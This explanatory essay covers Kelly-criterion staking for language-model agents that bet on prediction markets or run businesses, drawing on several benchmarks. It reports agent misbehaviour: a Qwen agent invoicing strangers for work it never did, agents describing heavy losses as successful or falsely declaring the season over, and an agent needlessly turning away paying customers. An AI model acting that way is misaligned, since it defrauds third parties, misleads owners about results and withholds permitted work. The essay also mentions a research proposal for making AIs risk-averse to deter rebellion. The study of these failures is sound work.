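Grady and colleagues name weak forecasts as the main cause of the losses and say that poor risk management often made them worse. The log scores support the emphasis on forecasts. GPT-5.4's log score was 0.016 worse than the market's, so full-Kelly bets on its forecasts would have shrunk its bankroll by about 1.6% a bet, or about 84% over 115 bets, even without the margin. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9%, probably because it abandoned the Kelly rule it had discussed and staked either a flat 4% to 8% of its bankroll or only pennies.

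An agent with wrong probability estimates usually goes bankrupt only if it also makes a staking error, because the Kelly formula never stakes everything on an uncertain bet. One bankrupt Gemini run staked a flat £10 on every bet, however little money it had left. The bankrupt GLM-5 run did use quarter Kelly, but it could have reached zero because of minimum stakes or because it sized several bets on the same day separately.

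A few runs changed their stakes or their model during the season. One Claude run cut its multiplier from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. The run that lost on Burnley rebuilt its model to blend in the bookmakers' odds, recovered from £135 to £219 and finished almost level. One GPT-5.4 run found that its model scored slightly worse than the closing odds and switched to penny bets for 60% of the matchdays.

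Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%. This is only a correlation, and the stronger models adapted more often. Comparisons within a single model give mixed results. The only Gemini run that retrained its model gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But Claude's most profitable run never adapted, and a GPT-5.4 run that kept switching between four betting rules had that model's worst result. It is also unclear how many runs were static, because the paper says in one place that seven runs never retrained and in another that a majority never did.

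### The same forecasts under different staking rules

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of staking by replaying their Polymarket agent's archived forecasts under five sets of rules, with the same prices and probabilities each time.

| Rule | Trades | Money staked | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
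| $10 where the gap exceeds five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass the agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the filters | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The filters reject trades with out-of-date prices, low confidence, thin trading or too much money already on the same event. The 16 trades they removed had lost about 26% of the money staked on them.

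The second row shows how much damage larger stakes can do when a forecaster's biggest disagreements with the market are mostly mistakes. The forecasts were poor overall, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

The last row is weaker evidence for quarter Kelly than it looks. Wang and colleagues did not test gap-proportional stakes on the 42 filtered trades, so the table doesn't show whether the Kelly formula or the filters produced the result. They calculated the 95% confidence interval, from +3.8% to +30.0%, as if the trades were independent, but the agent often considered related contracts, such as several on the oil price. A larger replay of 132 trades used only equal stakes and returned 5.9%, with an interval that included zero. The replay also did not test the agent's rule for closing losing positions early, because it held every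 position until it settled or the test ended.

### Newer agents

A test from November 2026 covers more recent models but does not use Kelly staking. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents disguised futures market data and a virtual balance of $10. The agents built forecasting models and staked money on them over four rounds. Each stake paid out in proportion to a score between −1 and +1, which rewarded both accuracy and originality.

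Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. The platform's own benchmark returned 28.2%, more than any agent. Bencsik and colleagues, who run the platform, attributed the gaps between the models to three causes.

| Gap in return, in percentage points | Weaker forecasting models | Missed rounds | Staking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
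| Opus 5.5 over Kimi K3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Staking mattered least in both comparisons, but half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything. In one experiment, such agents stopped while still building their models, and nothing restarted them. An owner who checked only placed bets would not notice this fault.

Language models can have useful information about their own confidence and still handle money badly. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models bet play money on whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each bettor started with 1,000,000 coins and bet at even odds in four rounds of 150 predictions. Bets of up to 1,000 coins won 74% of the time, while bets of 40,000 or more won 168 out of 170 times.

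In three of the nine runs, however, the model's stakes for a round exceeded its bankroll by about 0.2%. Todasco concludes that software outside the model should check the arithmetic. Many models also bet too little. If each had divided its whole bankroll equally among the 150 predictions in every round, the average final bankroll would have been about 7.0 million coins instead of 6.7 million. In the first round of one run, Qwen 3 Max staked one coin on each question, though 70% of its predictions were right.

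### Keeping the stake calculation outside the model

Detailed instructions may help an agent, but it may not follow them. When Grady and colleagues gave three Claude runs an expert checklist that included fractional Kelly, the average loss fell to 0.7%, though the agents still skipped some items. Wang and colleagues point to *Prediction Arena*, where the six models that traded on Kalshi lost between 16% and 31% and often ignored risk guidance in their prompts. The only limits that held were those in the trading software, which set a 15% cap per market and checked that the account could pay for each order.

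The safest arrangement is to let the language model submit only a probability and the evidence for it. Separate code reads the balance and the current price from the exchange, corrects the probability, calculates the stake, applies the caps and sends the order. The model should have no access to the exchange account. The owner can test the code with known cases. For example, at a price of 50 cents and a corrected probability of 60%, a multiplier of one quarter must give a stake of 5% of the bankroll.

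| Check | Failure it would have prevented or revealed |
|---|---|
| The order matches the stake the code calculated | Kimi K2.5's accidental bet of 98% |
| The balance comes from the exchange | Gemini's fixed bankroll of £200 |
| All open bets together stay under a limit | Gemini's 13 simultaneous bets |
| The bet has a positive edge after fees | Gemini's bets with an expected loss |
| The code skips a bet if the Kelly stake is below the minimum | Claude's oversized small bets |
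| An alert goes out if no forecast arrives on time | GPT-5.6 Sol's missed rounds |

The caps that limit losses to a better-informed opponent also limit losses from software faults. With a cap of 5% per bet, Kimi's garbled command could have cost about £13 instead of £251. A cap also matters when the code works as intended. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent estimated an 82% chance that the oil price would stay below $100, while the market implied 35%. The quarter Kelly stake was 18% of the bankroll, even though the agent had noted only medium confidence and conflicting price data.

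### Keeping records that show what went wrong

For each bet, the owner should record the agent's forecast, the corrected probability, the price, the calculated stake, the stake and price the exchange confirmed, and the result. If the confirmed stake is larger than the calculated one, the staking code or the connection to the exchange is faulty. Betting should stop after one such case until someone finds the cause. In the live events that Bencsik and colleagues studied, the platform sometimes attached a stake to the wrong model.

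Errors in the forecasts take much longer to find. The owner can look for them by comparing the believed edge with the realised edge, which is the agent's actual profit per unit staked. Suppose an agent buys 400 contracts at 50 cents and gives them an average 55% chance of winning, so its believed edge is 10%. If 204 of them win, the realised edge is 2%. But the standard error of the realised edge is five percentage points, so the record is consistent with having no edge and is only weak evidence against the believed edge of 10%.

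An even-money bet wins or loses the whole stake, so after n equal bets the realised edge has a standard error of about 1/√n. A contract that costs 50 cents and has a 52% chance of paying out gives an edge of 4%. The agent needs 2,500 bets for this edge to equal two standard errors, and about half of agents with such an edge would still fall below that threshold through bad luck. A stricter test would detect the edge 80% of the time and give a false positive for only 5% of agents with no edge.

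| True chance at a price of 50 cents | Edge | Bets until the edge equals two standard errors | Bets for the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 400 | about 620 |
| 52% | 4% | 2,500 | about 3,900 |
| 51% | 2% | 10,000 | about 15,500 |

At least 2,500 independent bets are therefore needed to distinguish a two-point advantage in probability from no advantage. At its rate of 115 bets a season, GPT-5.4 would take about 22 seasons to place that many. Confirming that full-Kelly stakes would make the bankroll grow takes about four times as many bets.

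Later prices can give a much faster, though less direct, answer. Suppose the price of a contract typically moves by five cents between the agent's purchase and the start of the event. If the agent's contracts gain two cents on average, that gain reaches two standard errors after about 25 independent bets. The test assumes that the final price is accurate and that the agent's own orders did not move it. The test cannot work for an agent that bets at closing odds, as those in KellyBench did.

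### Deciding in advance when to cut or stop

An owner who waits for thousands of results could lose most of the bankroll first. The owner should set the limit on cumulative losses before betting starts, when there are no recent results to explain away. Thorp's formula gives the chance that the bankroll will ever fall to a given share of its starting value, which can help the owner choose the limit. The table applies the formula to an agent that intends to bet quarter Kelly but may have overestimated its edge.

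| True edge, as a share of the believed edge | Chance of ever losing 30% of the starting bankroll | Chance of ever losing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 34% | 12.5% |
| A quarter | 70% | 50% |
| An eighth or less | 100% | 100% |

A 30% loss limit would wrongly stop about one accurate agent in twelve, and would eventually stop every agent whose true edge was at most an eighth of its estimate. A 50% limit would rarely stop an accurate agent but would allow a much larger loss. These figures assume small, separate bets.

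The agent that Wang and colleagues built measures its losses from its highest balance so far, not from its starting balance. This protects past gains, but even an accurate agent will eventually reach a loss limit measured this way if it bets for long enough, so reaching the limit does not prove that the forecasts are bad.

A fractional Kelly bettor already stakes less money after a loss because the bankroll is smaller, so cutting the multiplier as well is a separate decision. A lower multiplier makes sense if the results have lowered the owner's estimate of how much of the believed edge is real. Under the small-edge approximation, cutting it from 0.25 to 0.15, as in the Claude run, turns a shrinking bankroll into a growing one only if the true edge is between 7.5% and 12.5% of the believed edge.

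An owner could re-estimate the weight w after every 500 bets and set the new multiplier by a rule written down beforehand. Checking after every bet would produce many false alarms. If w falls to zero, the agent can keep forecasting with penny stakes or none, so the owner can see whether its forecasts improve.

The agent itself should not decide whether to stop. One GLM-5 run in KellyBench wrote three reports that correctly blamed its losses on a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage, but never corrected either. Another described a 55% loss as a "successful completion". One Kimi run announced 39 times that the season was over while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

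### Replaying past seasons

Replaying a past season can reveal execution faults before they cost money. In 13 of the 25 KellyBench runs, the agent had trouble using the betting tools, and an owner could find that fault within a few simulated matchdays. The owner can also introduce faults deliberately, such as a missing price, a garbled command or a partly filled order, and check that the code stops the bet.

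A full replay with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, according to Grady and colleagues. Once the owner has saved the forecasts, testing another staking rule on them costs almost nothing. The owner could easily try many rules and pick one that did best by luck, so they should hold back at least one season for a final test.

Replays are less reliable for estimating profits. The language model may have memorized the results. In one run, GPT-5.4's reasoning included the correct score of the match between Burnley and Manchester City, although the agent then used its statistical model. Information from the test period can also leak into the forecasts, as it did in 7 of the 25 runs. In the most profitable Claude run, the agent had reported a return of 9,858% on past data because it tested its model on data also used to train it. Quarter-Kelly stakes and an 8% cap limited the harm once the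 agent started betting, and it finished the season 21.5% ahead.

The choice of test days can cause a similar error. In a part of their study without betting, Bencsik and colleagues compared the accuracy agents claimed for their models with what the models achieved on later data, measuring accuracy as a correlation between −1 and 1. In 26 of the 28 runs that tested models on randomly chosen days, the agents claimed a figure more than 0.2 too high, because neighbouring days contained nearly the same information. In the 115 runs that kept the days in order, the claimed accuracy was typically close to the accuracy achieved. An owner should therefore test a model on a period later than its training data and leave a gap between the two.

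One past season can still mislead an owner. The practice year in Bencsik and colleagues' betting experiments showed the opposite pattern from the longer history, and eight agents reversed their forecasts in response. They lost 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed forecasts, while agents lost only 16 of the 714 other stakes. Running more copies of an agent on the same year adds little evidence, because the copies make similar bets. In one experiment, eight Opus 5.5 agents provided about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. An owner learns more for the same money by replaying several seasons.

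## Deciding whether the rule fits decisions outside betting markets

An agent that buys advertising, rents computing time or starts a business also stakes resources on its own estimate of success. It can use the Kelly rule to size these commitments if it makes many such choices, adds its gains to its budget, knows the most it can lose, and someone can score the outcomes. The rule suits a long series of similar investments, and few business decisions come in such a series. Ziemba gives the hedge fund Renaissance Medallion as a good example of one, because it makes thousands of trades lasting three to eight seconds each.

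### Where the conditions fail

Kelly's rule can apply to a series of different choices. The blog Entropic Thoughts applies its reasoning to a driver with $50,000 who must decide whether to replace worn car parts or wait. This is one of many such decisions the driver will make over a lifetime. The blog compares how each choice affects the driver's total wealth, including how losses compound, and reaches the opposite conclusion from a comparison of average costs.

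The long-run argument is weaker when success is very rare. Ziemba describes a lottery strategy, buying unpopular numbers, that has an edge of 82.7%. Most of that edge comes from the top prizes, so the Kelly stake is only $65 per $10 million of wealth, and a player would need millions of years to have a high chance of a large gain. An agent that funds long-shot research could similarly have a real advantage that never appears in its results.

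Computing time usually doesn't compound. Suppose a research agent gets 100 hours a week, can't save them, and can spend them on projects with a 10% chance of producing results worth 20 times the hours spent. The Kelly stake would be about 5 hours. But if the value of the results simply adds up, the agent is like Kelly's gambler who has one dollar a week to bet and can't reinvest his winnings, and it should give all its hours to the projects with the highest expected return. Research gains do compound if the agent's owner sets each budget in proportion to the last results. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found in an experiment that people's choices roughly fitted logarithmic utility when gains multiplied their wealth, and were close to maximising expected money when gains were added to it.

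A spending limit doesn't always limit the loss. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours the agents earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases, but running the models cost about $2,800, more than their combined $2,100 budget. One agent, Qwen 3.8, also billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. A real business could have faced lawsuits, with losses larger than any stake computed from a $300 budget.

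| Condition | Advertising | Computing time for research | Buying a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar choices | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Gains go back into the budget | Yes, if the owner leaves profits in | Rarely | After years |
| Known maximum loss | Yes, for honest advertisements with a spending cap | Yes | Only if the buyer isn't liable for its debts |
| Outcomes that someone can score | Within days or weeks | Often late or disputed | Once, years later |

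### Decisions without a market price

On a prediction market, an owner can correct an agent's forecast by moving it towards the price. A new product has no such price, and the nearest substitute is the success rate of similar projects. If an agent gives a campaign a 30% chance of paying for itself, 10% of similar campaigns have done so, and the agent's record supports weighting the two figures equally, the corrected probability is 20%. But the owner has to choose which campaigns count as similar, and no trader stands to profit by correcting a bad choice. The owner must also estimate the payoff, whereas a prediction-market contract pays either $1 or nothing.

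Ziemba discusses the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai's large one-off investment in Stewart Enterprises. It had an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling over two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, and Pabrai invested 10%. If the chance of losing everything had really been 20%, and the chance of doubling 61%, repeatedly staking 97.5% on such investments would have shrunk a typical bankroll by about 28% each time. Staking 10% would still have grown it by about 4% each time. Nobody can test a 1% estimate on a single investment, so the small stake made sense even for an investor who believed the numbers.

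*Bet Sizing at the Frontier* argues that in some decisions the probability is undefined because nobody can list the possible outcomes. A Kelly stake then gives false precision, and the essay recommends only that investors commit more where their advantage is greater. An agent can always produce a probability when asked, but the owner needs a record of past estimates and outcomes to correct it. Without that record, the owner has no basis for choosing a Kelly multiplier and would do better to set a fixed sum they can afford to lose.

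### Samuelson's objection

Even when every condition holds, the owner may not want the fastest growth. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that repeating a bet doesn't by itself make it acceptable to someone who would refuse it once. Repeating a bet that risks $100 a hundred times makes losing every bet extremely unlikely, but it raises the largest possible loss to $10,000.

Samuelson made his main attack on the Kelly rule in a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, which MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba later reprinted (Samuelson, 2011). He accepts that a Kelly investor will almost certainly end up ahead in a long enough sequence, but argues that this doesn't make the strategy best on average for a particular person. If someone values a final wealth of w at w^γ/γ, where γ is any number except zero, the Kelly strategy is worse than that person's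 best strategy, and isn't even a good approximation to it, however long the sequence. This is because the unlikely outcomes in which the Kelly strategy does worse are extreme enough to remain important. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), first published in 1979 and written in words of one syllable, Samuelson again concedes that the Kelly investor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

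Samuelson's letters to Ziemba describe three investors who can put money into a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal chances. Each investor keeps a fixed share of their wealth in the stock and the rest in cash. The last three columns show their results after ten rounds, as multiples of their starting wealth.

| Investor | Value placed on wealth w | Share in the stock | Median result | Mean result | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
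|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | −1/w | 22% | 5.2 | 9.3 | 5% |
| Dick (the Kelly investor) | ln w | 50% | 9.3 | 87 | 17% |
| Tom | √w | 100% | 1.0 | 1,878 | 38% |

Dick will probably finish ahead of both Tom and Harriet. But each of them would be worse off by their own standards if they copied him, because Harriet cares more than he does about avoiding bad outcomes and Tom cares more about rare, enormous gains. Playing for longer doesn't change these preferences.

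Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points as correct but argues that the rule is still useful. He illustrates the risk with 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. Full Kelly made a profit in 870 simulations and multiplied the starting sum by more than 100 in 166, but in the worst case it turned $1,000 into $18. Half Kelly made a profit in 954 and left $145 in the worst case, but it multiplied the starting sum by more than 100 only once.

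The economist Harry Markowitz, whose defence Ziemba quotes, points out that the answer depends on what the investor values as the game gets longer. Samuelson is right if the investor values final wealth in the same way at every length, but the Kelly rule becomes optimal in the long run if the investor values the growth rate achieved. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* tries to avoid relying on the investor's preferences. It treats the logarithm as the growth rate that one person experiences over time, rather than an average over many people who each play once. That explains why the logarithm matters when gains compound, but a person who cares about their wealth on a particular retirement date can still reasonably choose differently.

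In practice, the two sides disagree less about small stakes than about large ones. Ziemba recommends half Kelly, and Harriet would choose something close to it for much the same reason. Markowitz warns against staking more than full Kelly, but in Samuelson's view Tom makes no mistake by doing so. An owner who doesn't share Tom's tastes can treat full Kelly as an upper limit and choose a multiplier below it.

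### Whose attitude to risk counts

The owner's attitude to risk should determine the stakes, because the owner bears the losses. For the same reason, the relevant bankroll may be the owner's wealth rather than the agent's budget. Suppose an agent has a $1,000 budget and finds an even-money opportunity with a 60% chance of success. If it treats the budget as the whole bankroll, it stakes $200. An owner with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would be willing to stake $10,000, and so would want the agent to stake its whole budget, provided the owner will refill the budget after a loss. If a loss would end the project, the agent would also lose its later opportunities, and $200 may be closer to the right stake.

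*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) discusses conflicts that arise when an agent and the human it serves face different resource limits. An agent that stops running when its money is gone may be too careful with money the owner could easily replace. If it expects to stop soon anyway, it may gamble what is left. The owner therefore needs to specify to the agent, or preferably in the staking code, how much money backs the budget and what happens when the budget runs out.

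Researchers have started to measure models' default attitudes to risk. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes questions in which a model divides up a computing budget or chooses investments for a user, given a safe option and a riskier one with a higher expected return. An owner could use such questions to find out how a model handles risk without instructions.

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose a safety measure: training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' would then prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill argue that such systems could still be useful if their goals turn out to be good.

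However, this preference is much more cautious than Kelly betting when applied to an owner's money. A person with logarithmic utility would take the certain $40 only if they started with less than $80. A trading agent trained this way would have to keep its attitude to its own payments separate from its decisions about the owner's money.

It is also uncertain whether such training carries over to larger sums. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether models that learn caution on small gambles stay cautious when the stakes are astronomically high. An owner who tests an agent with $100 and then gives it $1 million faces a milder version of the same problem.

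### Copies that make the same mistakes

A company with 100 agents, each holding $1,000, can take much more risk than any one agent could alone. If each agent stakes its whole budget on an independent even-money opportunity with a 60% chance of success, the company gains 20% on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If all the agents bet on the same outcome, the company has a 40% chance of losing everything.

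Copies of one model are likely to choose the same bets. If two copies each place the full Kelly stake from one budget on the same event, together they stake double Kelly, and growth falls to about zero. If five copies each stake 20% of the budget on the 60% coin, they stake all of it. Code outside the models should therefore combine the copies' forecasts into one probability and place one stake.

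Agreement among copies might seem to justify a larger stake, but it adds little if they share the same errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The copies traded on questions with two possible answers, taken from a test of common misconceptions. Whether one copy was wrong had a correlation of 0.70 with whether another was. N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about

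N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. Going from 5 copies to 40 left this number almost unchanged.

Suppose one copy's typical error is as large as its true edge, so its forecast justifies betting half the Kelly stake. The average forecast of ten copies would justify 91% of the Kelly stake if the errors in their probabilities were independent, but only 58% if those errors had a correlation of 0.70. An owner who assumes independence and bets 91% when the correlation is 0.70 gets about two thirds of the growth available at 58%.

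Using models from different families helps, but only partly. They had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model answering separately, so ten of them are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models rated more highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

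The market in the experiment is a poor guide to real ones. Its agents followed a fixed rule that Begin and colleagues call Kelly-like, spending a share of their money equal to their confidence minus the price. An agent with 95% confidence and a price of 60 cents would spend 35% of its money under this rule, while the Kelly stake is 87.5%. The agents were also 90% to 100% confident regardless of their accuracy, and they did not adapt to other traders. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The correlations between copies are more reliable, since copies that answered without a market were almost as strongly correlated. They still come from small models and questions designed to attract common mistakes, so forecasts of real events by newer models could be either more or less correlated.

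### Fifteen businesses run by AI

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had three leading models invent and run five real businesses each. All fifteen lost money. Each business began with $1,000, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver every product within 24 hours. The spending column below is each model's revenue plus its losses.

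| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130, $311 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. They also cover only a little over three days, when a new business has paid for its website and advertising but has had little time to find customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Unlike the three-day test, this simulation gives a model many similar decisions and time to reinvest its profits.

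Astra came first by spending the least, as a Kelly bettor with no edge would, but that doesn't show it judged its chances well. Faisal reports that Astra turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Five businesses per model is also a small sample, especially since the same model chose all five ideas and launched them in the same week.

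Overconfidence may explain Claude's losses. All its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which at the typical rate would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, nearly enough to cover its spending if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. If Claude had planned on 4%, it badly overestimated its sales. If it had expected 1.7% and bought the advertisements to learn what customers wanted, it may have judged the odds correctly and accepted a loss. To tell which happened, a tester would need the agent's sales forecast from before it bought the advertisements.
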